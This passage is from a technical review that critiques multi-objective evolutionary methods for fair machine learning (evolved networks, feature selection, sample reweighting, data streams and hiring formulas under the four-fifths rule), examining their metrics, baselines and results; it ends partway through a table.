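Hypervolume here includes both fairness objectives, so a search that ignores them is bound to score badly, which helps explain the large gap between 0.136 and 0.006. Zhang and colleagues rescaled each objective to run from 0 to 1 and set the reference point at 1.1 for each. A single model with the lowest error on the front and the worst value on both fairness measures would therefore score 1.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.011, however accurate it was. Hypervolume rewards a wide front but doesn't show how much less accurate the fairer models were.

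For that, the useful figures are the test accuracies at the ends of each front:

| Dataset | Lowest error | Lowest group unfairness | Lowest individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| School exams | 78.7% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| German Credit | 76.5% | 71.3% | 71.1% |
| COMPAS | 65.0% | 58.1% | 47.1% |
| Law school exams | 90.0% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Card default | 82.3% | 74.0% | 22.1% |
| Adult income | 85.7% | 80.4% | 24.9% |
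| Bank marketing | 90.0% | 82.5% | 12.7% |
| Dutch occupations | 82.6% | 70.4% | 57.3% |

Models in the middle of the front will usually lose less accuracy than this. Still, the loss varies a lot, from almost nothing on the two exam datasets to more than twelve points for group fairness on the Dutch data.

The 22.1% accuracy on card default is what a network would get by predicting default for everyone. In that case, 22.1% of customers would have a benefit of 1 and the rest a benefit of 2, and with $\alpha = 2$ the formula gives $f_I = 0.0272$. The published value is 0.02724, so the "fairest" network almost certainly gave every customer the same answer and got its low $f_I$ that way. Default also seems to be the positive label here, which means the formula gives a double benefit to a customer wrongly marked as a defaulter. The network with the lowest group unfairness is 74.0% accurate, which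 is worse than the 77.9% from predicting that nobody defaults.

The group measure can also make a small gain look large. For small differences, $\sqrt{2f_G}$ is roughly the spread of the groups' average benefits as a share of the overall average. On COMPAS, this spread was about 4.6% for the most accurate network and about 4.1% for the network with the lowest $f_G$, which was seven points less accurate.

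### The comparison with Multi-FR

Zhang and colleagues used Multi-FR, a gradient method developed for online shopping recommendations, as their outside baseline. It combines the gradients of several objectives, sets their weights during training, and returns one model. Zhang and colleagues ran four versions, which differ in how they rescale the gradients, and measured the share of trials in which the evolved population contained a network that dominated Multi-FR's model.

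Against the version without rescaling, that share was 100% on every dataset, but that version is a weak baseline, with only 52% accuracy on both COMPAS and card default. Against the other three versions, the share was at least 60% on German Credit, COMPAS, bank marketing and the school exams, but only 2% to 37% on Adult income and 7% to 24% on the Dutch data. On those last two datasets, most of the evolved networks were different from Multi-FR's model but neither better nor worse.

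The count also favours the evolved networks, because 100 networks have many more chances to dominate one model than one model has to dominate them. On the school exam data, the rescaled versions of Multi-FR dominated between 28% and 39% of the evolved networks. On four datasets, at least one version of Multi-FR was also more accurate than the best evolved network, though never by more than 0.7 points. The evolved population clearly offers more choice, since it covered much more of the front than Multi-FR's models, which fell in one small region.

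La Cava and Moore's result raises the question of whether evolution adds anything to gradient training, and none of these comparisons tests this. All three objectives have gradients, so the bursts of training could push networks along the front without crossover, mutation or selection. Hypervolume rises over the generations, but the networks also receive more training with each one. Zhang and colleagues did not run a fair control, which would give the same bursts of training to 100 separate networks without evolving them.

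### Nine objectives and eight unused measures

Zhang and colleagues' second experiment relied more on evolution, optimising prediction error and eight group fairness measures at once. The fairness measures count yes-or-no decisions, so gradient training could use only the error, and fairness had to come from mutation, crossover and selection. The researchers raised the population to 300 and the mutation noise to at least ten times its earlier level, halved the number of generations to 100, and increased the number of datasets from eight to fifteen.

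Zhang and colleagues then scored the networks on eight measures that the search had not used. Hypervolume on these measures rose during the search for twelve of the fifteen datasets. They concluded that their models are "very robust against different fairness metrics".

The evidence for this is much weaker than it sounds. They took the eight training measures from an earlier study of correlations, which had picked them because they stand in for the other eight. Going through the definitions shows how close the two sets are:

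| Measure not used in training | Closest training measure |
|---|---|
| Gap in true positive rates (equal opportunity) | Gap in false negative rates, which is the same number |
| Equalised odds | Average of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates |
| Ratio of error rates | Gap in error rates |
| Ratio of false positive rates | Gap in false positive rates |
| Gap in the share of positive predictions that are wrong | Ratio of the same shares |
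| Gap in the share of positive predictions that are right | Ratio of the shares that are wrong |
| Demographic parity as a gap | None |
| Demographic parity as a ratio | None |

Six of the eight measures are training measures in another form, and one is identical to a training measure. Only demographic parity is new, and the earlier study found that both versions of it correlate with training measures. So the experiment shows that a search that reduces some gaps also reduces gaps correlated with them. It provides little evidence about measures that conflict with the training measures, and Zhang and colleagues expect that optimising group measures alone will harm individual fairness.

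On four datasets (card default, bank marketing, student records and diabetes), hypervolume rose when Zhang and colleagues calculated it from error and the eight measures used in training, and also when they used error and the eight measures left out of training, but it fell when they combined all sixteen. They did not explain this result and left it for future work.

### Ensembles built from a Pareto front

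Someone still has to choose a model from a front. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this choice by combining several networks from the final population into an ensemble, which averages their predictions. They set aside an eighth of the data to pick the members and tried four selection rules. The first takes every non-dominated network, and the second takes only the best performers among them. The third takes 50 networks at "knee" points, where a small further gain on one objective requires a large loss on another. The fourth takes 50 networks spread as widely as possible.

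The baselines were five ensembles of standard classifiers, such as decision trees and random forests, none of them trained for fairness. Zhang and colleagues compared the nine ensembles by the geometric mean of the error rate and the eight training measures, where lower is better. The ensemble of best performers had the best average rank, 3.47. It was significantly better than each baseline on seven to nine of the fifteen datasets and significantly worse on three or four. The other three evolved ensembles had average ranks of 4.33 to 4.93, and one baseline, at 4.73, ranked ahead of one of them.

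The four evolved ensembles ranked lowest on accuracy alone. The one that ranked first on the geometric mean had the worst average accuracy rank, 7.8.

The geometric mean is a poor way to balance error rate and fairness gaps, because one tiny gap can offset a large error. If a model has an error rate of 0.20 and all eight gaps are 0.10, its score is 0.108. If the error rate rises to 0.30 and one gap falls to 0.001, the score improves to 0.068. A model that gives everyone the same answer has several gaps of exactly zero, so its score is a perfect 0 however often it is wrong.

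The ensemble of best performers also ranked first of the nine methods when demographic parity was measured as a gap between groups' acceptance rates, and last when it was measured as a ratio. This can happen when a model accepts very few people. If it accepts 2% of one group and 1% of another, the gap is only one percentage point, but the ratio is 0.5, well below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule.

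### Choosing the objectives during the search

The fixed list of eight measures was a weak point, and the group tried to avoid using one in its next paper, *Fairness-aware Multiobjective Evolutionary Learning* (Zhang, Liu and Yao, 2024). Their method, FaMOEL, starts with 26 objectives (accuracy and 25 fairness measures) and selects a new subset in each generation.

For the first nine generations, the search uses all 26 objectives. After that, it measures the correlation between each pair of objectives across the current population and averages this over the last ten generations. It picks the objective that conflicts most with the others, drops every objective whose correlation with it is above 0.22, and repeats this with the remaining objectives until none are left. It then uses the picked objectives to choose which networks become parents and which survive.

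The reason for doing this is that correlations between measures can change during a search. In data on drug consumption, the gap in false omission rates (the share of negative predictions that are wrong) correlated positively with a family of inequality measures in generation 1 and negatively in generation 50. A list that represents all the measures at the start of a search can therefore stop representing them partway through.

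Zhang and colleagues tested FaMOEL on twelve datasets, with 50 trials on each. They compared it with a search that used all 26 objectives throughout and with one that used a fixed set of seven, made up of accuracy and one measure from each of six clusters. FaMOEL had a larger hypervolume than the full set on nine datasets and tied on three. Against the fixed set, it won on six, tied on four and lost on two. Its winning margins were small. On the law school data, it scored 75.6, compared with 72.9 for the fixed set and 67.0 for all 26 objectives. The highest possible score is about 114.

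An earlier study had derived the clusters behind the fixed set from seven of the twelve datasets. FaMOEL beat the fixed set on only two of those seven, but on the other five it won four times and tied once. This is what one would expect if a fixed set works mainly on the data it came from. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether finding a good set for each dataset was enough, by running a search that used only the objectives FaMOEL had picked most often on that dataset. FaMOEL beat this search on seven datasets and lost on one, so changing the objectives during the search does seem to help.

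The program treats accuracy as one of the 26 objectives and can drop it like any other. On German Credit and the law school data, accuracy was not among the objectives it picked most often. The main comparisons all combine the 26 objectives into one figure, and the paper gives no separate accuracy results, so readers cannot tell how much accuracy, if any, was lost to gain hypervolume.

### Evolved causal graphs

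Irfan, Loughran and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Approach to Balance Fairness and Accuracy*, evolved a model that is meant to be explainable. Grammar rules turn each candidate, a list of integers, into a graph with arrows between features, such as age, loan purpose and account balance, and from features to creditworthiness. The program fits a Bayesian network with this structure to the training data to estimate each applicant's probability of being creditworthy. NSGA-II then sorts the candidates on accuracy and on the difference in true positive rates between women and men, which is the search's only fairness measure.

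The search ran 30 times on German Credit, with 100 candidates, 50 generations and a test set of 201 people. Three graphs tied as the best compromise, with a gap of 0.0042 and an accuracy of 68.7%. Another graph had a gap of 0.026 and an accuracy of 70.1%. Across all runs, the average gap was 0.101 and the average accuracy was 66.9%.

The class balance of the test set undermines these results. Irfan and colleagues report that 140 of the 201 people are in the larger class, so a model that puts everyone in that class is 69.7% accurate with no gap, and it dominates the three best graphs.

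The smaller class contains 45 men and 16 women, so a gap of 0.0042 means the model correctly classified either 3 of the men and 1 of the women, or 42 and 15. In the first case, the gap is small because the model misclassified almost everyone in the class, men and women alike.

The labels seem to be swapped as well. Irfan and colleagues count 700 bad credit risks and 300 good ones, whereas Zhang, Liu and Yao's description of the same data has 2.33 good risks for each bad one. If they are swapped, the search equalised the chance of spotting a bad borrower, not the chance that a good one gets a loan. The published algorithm also scores candidates on their predictions for the test set. If the program ran that way, the results are weak evidence of how the graphs would do with new applicants.

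The arrows are not good evidence about causes either. One of the three best graphs has an arrow from loan length to the borrower's age, and another has an arrow from apartment type to age. The search kept these arrows because they improved the scores. Irfan and colleagues accept that only interventions could confirm that the features are causes, and they leave such tests to later work.

### Why later searches leave the model to ordinary training

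Network size limits all of these methods. A network with 100 inputs, 64 hidden units and one output has about 6,500 weights, and Zhang and colleagues trained 100 or more such networks side by side. They concede that computing time will grow if the networks become very large, and suggest parallel processing. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), deep learning researchers mostly combine fairness objectives into a weighted sum and optimize it using gradients because these methods scale poorly to large networks.

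Some researchers still use evolution, but for a smaller task. La Cava later developed Cava Lab's *FOMO* (2023), which adds a multi-objective search to existing machine learning methods and evolves the weights they use in training. *FairRF* (2026) evolves the settings of a random forest together with changes to the sensitive data, while the usual training algorithm builds the trees.

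## Evolving the settings, features and weights used in training

A random forest can contain thousands of branching rules, but a short list of choices controls how a standard program builds it. Several research groups evolve that list and let the program build the model. A candidate may hold the learning algorithm's settings, the features the algorithm can use, or the weight given to each group of people in the training data. The search scores a candidate by training a model from it and measuring the model's error and fairness. It then sorts and selects candidates in the same way as searches that evolve networks and formulas.

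### Settings

Valdivia, Sánchez-Monedero and Casillas (2020), in *How fair can we go in machine learning?*, tuned decision trees in this way. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a person, ending in a "leaf" that holds the prediction. Each candidate had five settings: the rule for choosing questions, the maximum depth, the smallest group that can still be split, the maximum number of leaves, and the weight of positive cases relative to negative ones.

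NSGA-II evolved 50 candidates for 300 generations with two objectives. One was the gap in false positive rates between two groups, such as white and non-white defendants, and the other was an error score, defined as one minus the geometric mean of the true positive and true negative rates. A tree that gives everyone the same answer has a zero for one of those rates, so its error is 1, the worst possible, even though it can be 70% accurate on German Credit.

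The table compares the most accurate tree on each front with the tree halfway along it (a quarter of the way along for Adult income). The figures are test-data averages over ten runs.

| Data | Error | Gap in false positive rates (points) | Rise in error | Fall in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.182 to 0.194 | 7.2 to 5.8 | 6% | 19% |
| German Credit | 0.324 to 0.355 | 17.0 to 11.3 | 10% | 34% |
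| COMPAS, any reoffending | 0.337 to 0.362 | 12.9 to 7.0 | 8% | 46% |
| COMPAS, violent reoffending | 0.332 to 0.374 | 10.3 to 5.5 | 13% | 47% |

Valdivia and colleagues describe larger gains than these. They report a "fairness improvement" of 81%, 66%, 54% and 53% on the four datasets, but those figures are the share of the gap that remained. On Adult income, for example, the remaining gap of 5.8 is 81% of the original 7.2. They make the same mistake when they report that trees with the same error as the COMPAS tool were 67% and 71% fairer. By their own figures, the trees had a gap of 9.9 points on both kinds of reoffending, compared with 14.8 and 13.9 for COMPAS, so the gap was 33% and 29% smaller. The trees also had COMPAS's own score among their twelve inputs, so the result suggests that a developer can correct COMPAS, but not that they can replace it.

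The slip also distorts the comparison behind Valdivia and colleagues' conclusion that trees improved fairness more than logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. Logistic regression actually cut the gap by 29% to 84%, but it started from larger gaps and its error rose by 17% to 28%. On the main COMPAS data, the halfway models ended with similar gaps (7.0 points for the tree and 6.0 for logistic regression) but errors of 0.36 and 0.42. Trees were still the better choice there because they lost less accuracy.

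The trees were less fair on new people. The halfway tree for German Credit had a gap of 4.4 points on the validation data that guided the search and 11.3 points on the test data. The validation set had only about 190 people, and a search that compares 15,000 trees on so few people will pick some that look fair by luck. On Adult income, which has far more people, the gaps were 4.0 and 5.8 points.

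The fairer trees were also harder to read. On the main COMPAS data, the average number of leaves rose from about 50 for the most accurate tree to 467 for the fairest. Valdivia and colleagues think a tree has to divide people more finely to equalise false positives. In predicting violent reoffending, fairer trees tended to come from settings that gave reoffenders less weight. A tree trained that way predicts that fewer people will reoffend, so it produces fewer false positives in both groups and the difference between the groups shrinks.

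Robertson and colleagues' ManyFairHPO also tunes settings for several fairness measures at once. *FairRF* also alters the training data. Each of its candidates combines five settings of a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, with the share of training records in which the program flips the protected attribute, for example from woman to man. The share runs from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, so the search never tries unaltered data. Together, the settings and the share give 13,230 possible candidates.

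Flipping the attribute in a random half of the training records makes it useless to the forest, although other features can still act as proxies for it. If it is flipped in every training record, the forest applies to women what it learned from men, and the reverse, because the test records are unchanged. NSGA-II optimises only accuracy and the parity gap, but the tests also covered equal opportunity and a measure close to equalised odds. Across 26 baselines and 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, *FairRF* found that the method made ordinary classifiers significantly fairer with little change in prediction quality, and did so more consistently across the fairness measures than rival methods.

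### Features

A string of zeros and ones is enough to encode a feature subset, with a 1 for each feature the model may use. German Credit has 20 features, so it has more than a million possible subsets. *Fair Feature Subset Selection using Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Ur Rehman, Nadeem and Malik, 2022) used NSGA-II to search these strings on German Credit and Adult income. Its objectives were the parity gap and the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive people the model finds.

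The fairest models in this study were close to useless. On German Credit, a logistic regression with four features had a parity gap of zero and an F1 of 0.82. About 70% of the applicants are good risks, so accepting everybody also gives a gap of zero and an F1 of

$$\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 1}{0.7 + 1} = 0.82$$

On Adult income, two of the three fairest models had an F1 of about 0.001 or less, so they predicted a high income for almost nobody. On the German data, the logistic regression with the highest F1 used nine features and scored 0.86, up from 0.83 with all features, while its parity gap grew from 8 to 9 points. Ur Rehman and colleagues give figures only for the two ends of each front, so it is hard to tell whether choosing features produced a good compromise between them.

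A developer who cares most about accuracy can avoid useless models by building that priority into the search. Brookhouse and Freitas did this for random forests in *Fair Feature Selection with a Lexicographic Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithm* (2022). They based their error score on the same geometric mean that Valdivia's team used. Their four fairness measures were the parity gap, the gap in false positive rates, the gap in false negative rates and consistency (the share of a person's nearest neighbours who get the same prediction). They scored all four from 0 to 1, with 1 as the best.

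When two candidates compete to become a parent, the more accurate one wins if their accuracies differ by more than 0.01. Otherwise, the program compares them on four fairness measures, once for each of the 24 possible orders of the measures. In each comparison, the candidate that is ahead by more than 0.01 on the first measure wins, and if neither is, the program moves to the next measure. The candidate that wins the most comparisons becomes the parent. Each measure comes first in six of the orders, so a candidate that is ahead by more than 0.01 on three measures and behind by more than 0.01 on the fourth wins by 18 comparisons to 6.

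Brookhouse and Freitas tested this on seven datasets, each with one or more protected attributes, for a total of 21 problems. Compared with a forest that used every feature, the search did not significantly reduce accuracy, and it significantly improved one of the four fairness measures, the gap in false positive rates. It did worse on consistency in 15 of the 21 problems, but that difference was not significant. Compared with a simple method that adds features one at a time for accuracy alone, the search significantly improved three of the four measures. The 21 problems overlap considerably, as twelve come from two datasets of 396 and 650 school pupils, where the attributes treated as protected include alcohol consumption and being in a romantic relationship.

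In *Fair Feature Selection*, Brookhouse and Freitas (2023) compared this algorithm with a version of NSGA-II adapted from the work of Ur Rehman's team. The NSGA-II version had two objectives, the same accuracy measure and the average of the four fairness scores. Since NSGA-II returns a whole front, they picked one member by the same accuracy-first rule. The lexicographic algorithm was more accurate on 18 of the 21 problems. On each fairness measure, it did better on 11 problems and worse on 10, so the extra accuracy does not seem to have reduced fairness.

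They also compared the single lexicographic solution with every member of the Pareto fronts. Over all 21 problems, it dominated about 18% of those members, about 1% dominated it, and neither was better in the other 81% of cases. Brookhouse and Freitas suggest that the lexicographic search did well because it concentrated on the accurate end of the front, while NSGA-II spread the same effort over the whole front. This is a reason to set priorities before searching, at least for a developer who already knows that accuracy comes first. Anyone who wants to see how much fairness they could gain by giving up a little accuracy still needs the front.

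The comparison is only loosely controlled. The lexicographic figures match the averages over ten test splits from the 2022 paper, while the NSGA-II figures seem to come from a single split. For the maths pupils, all the NSGA-II consistency scores are multiples of 0.005, as 40 pupils with five neighbours each would give. Noise from a small split doesn't obviously favour either algorithm, but it makes the 11-to-10 results on fairness rather uninformative. The two algorithms also combine the fairness measures differently, one by contests and the other by averaging, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of putting accuracy first.

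Averaging the fairness measures can hide a very bad score on one of them. In one problem with the maths pupils, where the protected attribute was drinking on working days, the NSGA-II solution scored 0.85 on parity, 0.84 on consistency, 0.88 on false negatives and 0.23 on false positives. The average is 0.70, but a score of 0.23 means the false positive rates of the two groups were 77 points apart. The search would rank this solution above an equally accurate one that scores 0.69 on all four measures and has no gap larger than 31 points.

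Such trade-offs are likely because the fairness measures conflicted in Brookhouse and Freitas's earlier results. Consistency and the false positive score had a correlation of −0.59, so a search can often improve one by worsening the other. Brookhouse and Freitas's contests between candidates don't prevent this, because they ignore how far ahead a candidate is. A candidate that is 0.02 better on three measures and 0.60 worse on the fourth still wins by 18 to 6. Treating the four measures as separate objectives would keep the even candidate in the search but produce a larger front. Using the lowest of the four scores as the objective would also work, and would rate the uneven solution at 0.23.

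### Weights on the training data

Most learning algorithms let a developer give some training examples more weight than others, so that mistakes on them count for more. A standard formula computes such weights directly from the data, with no search:

$$W = \frac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group and label})}$$

*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) illustrates reweighing with ten firefighters who took a promotion exam. Five of the seven white candidates and one of the three Hispanic candidates were promoted. Each candidate's weight is their group's share of all candidates, times the share of all candidates with the same outcome, divided by the share who have both that group and that outcome. The promoted Hispanic candidate therefore gets a weight of 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.1 = 1.8, and each promoted white candidate gets 0.7 × 0.6 /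 0.5 = 0.84. Among those not promoted, each Hispanic candidate gets 0.6 and each white candidate gets 1.4. Weighting changes the promotion rate from 33% for Hispanic candidates and 71% for white candidates to 60% for both, so the algorithm learns from data in which race and promotion are unrelated.

These computed weights take almost no computing time and can be hard to improve on. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *GESD*, compared them with an NSGA-II search over three settings of a neural network: the learning rate, the length of training and the cut-off for a positive decision. One objective was the parity gap. Another was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random positive person above a random negative one. The third was a new measure of whether explanations of the model's decisions are equally stable in both groups. They calculate it by making small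 random changes to a person's data and recording how much the estimated influence of each feature changes.

Popoola and Sheppard's results are mixed, although they conclude that their search improves both prediction and fairness. On German Credit, the evolved network had a parity gap of 0.12 and an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.24 and 0.69 for a logistic regression with computed weights. On the maths pupils' data, the logistic regression was better on all five measures, with a parity gap of 0.04 compared with 0.16 for the evolved network. The logistic regression had the smaller parity gap on three of the four datasets.

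The choice of objectives may be part of the problem. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the search can shrink the parity gap by moving the cut-off until nearly everyone gets the same decision, without lowering AUC. On the Portuguese-language pupils, the evolved network had the highest AUC of the four methods (0.94) and the lowest F1 (0.69), as a badly placed cut-off would produce.

A search can also look for the weights themselves. *Optimizing fairness tradeoffs in machine learning with multiobjective meta-models* (La Cava, 2023) tests two kinds of candidate in the FOMO method. The first is a list of weights between 0 and 1, one for every person in the training data, which meant 997 numbers for a dataset on crime in American communities. The second is a small "meta-model", a formula that turns a person's protected attributes into a weight. It needed 19 parameters for the communities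 data and 8, instead of 1,010, for an Adult income sample. With a meta-model, people with the same protected attributes always get the same weight, and the number of parameters does not grow with the number of people.

La Cava paired AUC with a measure of subgroup fairness. For false negatives, the measure is

$$\max_G \; \alpha(G) \times \left| FNR - FNR(G) \right|$$

where $FNR$ is the false negative rate for everyone, $FNR(G)$ is the rate in subgroup $G$, and $\alpha(G)$ is the share of all people who are both in $G$ and truly positive. The multiplication by $\alpha$ stops tiny groups from dominating the measure through chance, but it also makes their troubles nearly invisible. Take a subgroup with 2% of the people, half of them positive. If the model misses its positive members 40 points more often than average, the subgroup contributes 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004. A subgroup with 40% of the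 people and a gap of only 5 points contributes 0.01.

The experiments used four datasets of roughly 400 to 2,000 people, with 20 trials each and a limit of one hour per run. La Cava compared FOMO with GerryFair, which La Cava and Moore had used as a baseline for evolved formulas. He ran GerryFair with 100 different trade-offs between error and fairness, so that it also returned a set of models. FOMO had the larger median hypervolume in every comparison except on the pupils' data, where its median was larger only with logistic regression. The meta-model gave no significant gain in hypervolume over direct weights. La Cava had hoped that it would generalise better, since it cannot adjust the weights of individuals, but its proven benefit is that it makes the search much smaller.

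The comparison with GerryFair does not show whether evolved weights beat computed ones, because GerryFair is a different kind of method. Saini and colleagues compared the two kinds of weights on eleven datasets, using a random forest with fixed settings. Their candidates were smaller still, with one weight between 0 and 2 for each combination of protected group and label, which makes four weights for one binary attribute and eight for two. NSGA-II evolved 20 candidates for 50 generations. To match the number of candidates in the search, they trained 1,000 forests with different random seeds using computed weights, and another 1,000 using equal weights.

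Each search paired one measure of predictive performance with one measure of fairness. The table shows the number of datasets on which the evolved weights had a significantly larger hypervolume than both alternatives.

| Objectives | Datasets won, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and parity gap | 10 |
| AUC and parity gap | 7 |
| AUC and subgroup false negatives | 5 |
| Accuracy and subgroup false negatives | 2 |

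Both wins in the last row were on hospital data from Los Angeles, used to predict the risk of depression after childbirth. In a statistical analysis of all the runs, the advantage of evolved weights depended on the fairness measure but not on the choice between accuracy and AUC. Computed weights did no better than equal weights on either fairness measure.

Saini's team think parity is easy to improve because a model can do it by making outcomes worse. In their example, group A has two people and group B has four. At first the model accepts nobody from A and three people from B. After reweighting, it accepts only one person from B and still nobody from A. The parity gap falls from 75 to 25 points and accuracy stays at 67%, but nobody in A is better off and a qualified person in B has lost a place.

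That can't be the whole explanation, because the same change also halves the false negative measure in this example, from 0.111 to 0.056. The scale of the measures probably also matters. Saini and colleagues set the reference point for hypervolume at 1 on both axes, so a single model's hypervolume is its accuracy times one minus its unfairness. In the example, the change adds 0.33 to the hypervolume for parity but only 0.04 to the hypervolume for false negatives, because the false negative measure multiplies every gap by the small number $\alpha$. Ordinary differences in accuracy between runs can easily hide an improvement of 0.04.

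The experiment also gives little evidence about whether evolution itself helps. A thousand forests with different weights will cover many more trade-offs than a thousand that differ only in their random seeds, and a wider spread tends to raise hypervolume. La Cava and Moore found that a random population of formulas did as well as an evolved one. Saini and colleagues could have checked for this by testing a thousand forests with random weights, but they did not. They also built all their fronts from results on the test data, which makes every method look better than it is, since the best of a thousand models on a given test set owes its score partly to luck.

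### When the data keep changing

A bank that scores applicants every day cannot rely on one search for long, because the applicants and the economy change. In *Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimisation for Fairness-Aware Self Adjusting Memory Classifiers in Data Streams*, Amarasinghe, Pham and colleagues (2024) developed EMOSAM for data that stream in windows of 1,000 records. For each new person, its classifier predicts the most common outcome among the most similar past people. It keeps a short-term memory of recent records and a long-term memory of older ones that still agree with them.

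Each candidate is a list of weights between 0 and 1, one per feature, that set how much each feature counts when the classifier measures similarity. For example, lowering the weight of a feature that is a proxy for sex makes men and women with similar records look more alike. The search uses a particle swarm, a method related to evolutionary algorithms in which candidates move through the space of possible weights towards good positions found so far. It scores each candidate by accuracy and parity gap on the current window. EMOSAM then uses the whole front as an ensemble that classifies by majority vote.

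The program records the parity gap in each window and uses a statistical filter to separate the trend over the last five windows from short-term ups and downs. It searches again when the trend has reached 10 points and the latest gap is above the trend. Amarasinghe and colleagues compared this with a new search in every window. The two versions did not differ significantly in error or parity gap, but the selective one took much less time. On two of the six datasets, the gap never reached the limit and the search never ran.

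Compared with the same classifier without feature weights, EMOSAM reduced the parity gap on the bank marketing data from 11.9 points to 1.8 and lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 88.2%. On the Dutch occupation data, it reduced the gap from 39.6 points to 26.9, which is still very large, and raised accuracy from 76.9% to 79.4%. FABBOO, a method that adds extra copies of rare cases, nearly closed the gap on the Dutch data but was only 70.9% accurate. An earlier evolutionary method, FOMOS, was more accurate than EMOSAM on five of the six datasets but had a larger gap on all six.

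The experiments assume that the true label of every record is available as soon as its window closes. A lender, however, learns only months or years later whether a borrower repaid. The trigger would still work, because the parity gap does not need those labels, but a new search would have to measure accuracy on earlier borrowers just when the data have changed.

### The cost of training every candidate

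Except in the data-stream work, every candidate needs at least one new training run, whereas computed weights need only one run in total. Valdivia's team trained about 15,000 trees per search. Brookhouse and Freitas also trained 15,000 models, using 100 candidates, 50 generations and three rounds of internal testing for each candidate. Saini's team tested each of 1,000 candidates ten times, which took 10,000 forests per search and nearly nine million for the evolved-weights part of the study.

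This is practical for small models. Training 15,000 forests on one processor takes a little over four hours if each takes a second, but the same search would take 41 years with a model that takes a day to train. Candidates in the same generation can train side by side, but each generation has to wait for the one before it, so with 50 machines and 300 generations the search would still last 300 days. EMOSAM can search again in the middle of a stream because its classifier has no separate training stage. Each search tries about 300 sets of feature weights, and testing each set only requires comparing the 1,000 records in the window with the stored ones.

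Smaller candidates do not reduce the computing needed for each training run, though they may reduce the number of runs that a search needs. Saini and colleagues argue that the extra computing may be worth it in medicine and criminal justice, where unfair decisions do the most harm. That depends on how much the search improves on computed weights, which take less computing. On subgroup false negatives, their evolved weights significantly beat computed ones on six of the eleven datasets when the search also optimised AUC, but on only three when it also optimised accuracy.

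## Scoring job applicants under the four-fifths rule

Geden and Andrews searched for hiring formulas using data from three large companies, with a fairness limit taken from American employment law. Each formula is a list of weights, one for each part of an assessment, so it needs no training run, and a program can evaluate it on a thousand people almost instantly.

### Adverse impact and its test

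In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The Court held that this could be unlawful even if the company had no intent to discriminate. Lawyers call such an effect adverse impact or disparate impact, and distinguish it from disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected attribute.

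Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes the three steps of a claim in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer then shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

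The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Guidelines treat a selection procedure that has an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, for example with data showing that scores predict job performance.

The same scoring formula can pass or fail the rule depending on how many people the employer hires. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, and one group's average is half a standard deviation lower. If 90% of the higher-scoring group clears the cut-off, 78% of the lower-scoring group does, and the ratio of 0.87 passes. If 50% of the higher-scoring group clears it, 31% of the lower-scoring group does, and the ratio of 0.62 fails. Geden and Andrews do not state the hiring rate behind their results.

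### Weights set by hand

The usual way to build a hiring formula is rational weighting. Personnel selection psychologists choose the weights, guided by the data, published research and rules of thumb, and check that the formula predicts performance without excluding any group too often. The method is easy to explain, but it is slow and hard to replicate. A simpler alternative, unit weighting, gives every part of the assessment the same weight.

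In earlier Pareto work, De Corte, Sackett and Lievens weighed how well tests predict performance against their adverse impact. Geden and Andrews call such results promising, but object that the studies did not compare their formulas with a strong baseline such as rational weighting.

### The search

Geden and Andrews kept the experts' scoring method, a weighted sum of an applicant's results on each activity, such as a maths test or a questionnaire about work history. The weights are multiples of 0.05, are never negative and add up to 1, so an employer can tell an applicant, for example, that work history counts for 15% of the score.

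Each performance objective uses one kind of manager rating. The program adds up the ratings of the people the formula would select and compares the sum with the highest possible total. If the formula picks three people rated 5, 4 and 3 when three people rated 5 are available, its total falls short by 3.

For their three fairness objectives, which cover women, Black people and Latinx people, Geden and Andrews used smoothed differential fairness instead of using the four-fifths ratio directly, because the ratio is unstable in small groups. For example, a group of 31 employees would have about 22 in the training data. If the formula selects 25% of the majority, selecting five of those 22 gives a ratio of 0.91 and selecting four gives 0.73, so a difference of one person changes whether the formula passes. Smoothed differential fairness is based on the logarithm of the ratio between groups' rates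 and adds a small constant to the counts to reduce these jumps.

The program draws its first formulas from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. This distribution can spread the formulas evenly over all valid ones. With three activities, 12% of evenly spread formulas give one activity more than 80% of the weight. Drawing random numbers and dividing each by their total produces too few of these lopsided formulas, about 3%.

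Each child is also drawn from a Dirichlet distribution centred on one parent, so the step that Geden and Andrews call crossover never combines two formulas and works as a second mutation. If rounding makes the weights add up to 1.05, the program subtracts 0.05 from one chosen at random. These children drift less towards the centre than repaired ones, but the study includes no search with ordinary operators, so it is unknown how much the new operators improved the results.

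### The comparison with the experts

The data cover 922 people in sales jobs at a retailer, 377 entry-level managers at a service company and 416 bankers. The sales and management data each have five activities and three kinds of rating, and the banking data have six activities and five kinds of rating. Each kind of rating is an objective, so with the three fairness objectives there are six for sales and management and eight for banking. Geden and Andrews dropped employees whose raters lacked confidence or didn't know them well enough, which removed about a quarter of the sales and banking samples.

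They split each dataset ten times, with 70% for the search and 30% for testing. They tested only the formulas that passed the four-fifths check on the training data. The table gives the average number of formulas each method returned, followed by its hypervolume.

| Method | Sales | Leadership | Banker |
|---|---|---|---|
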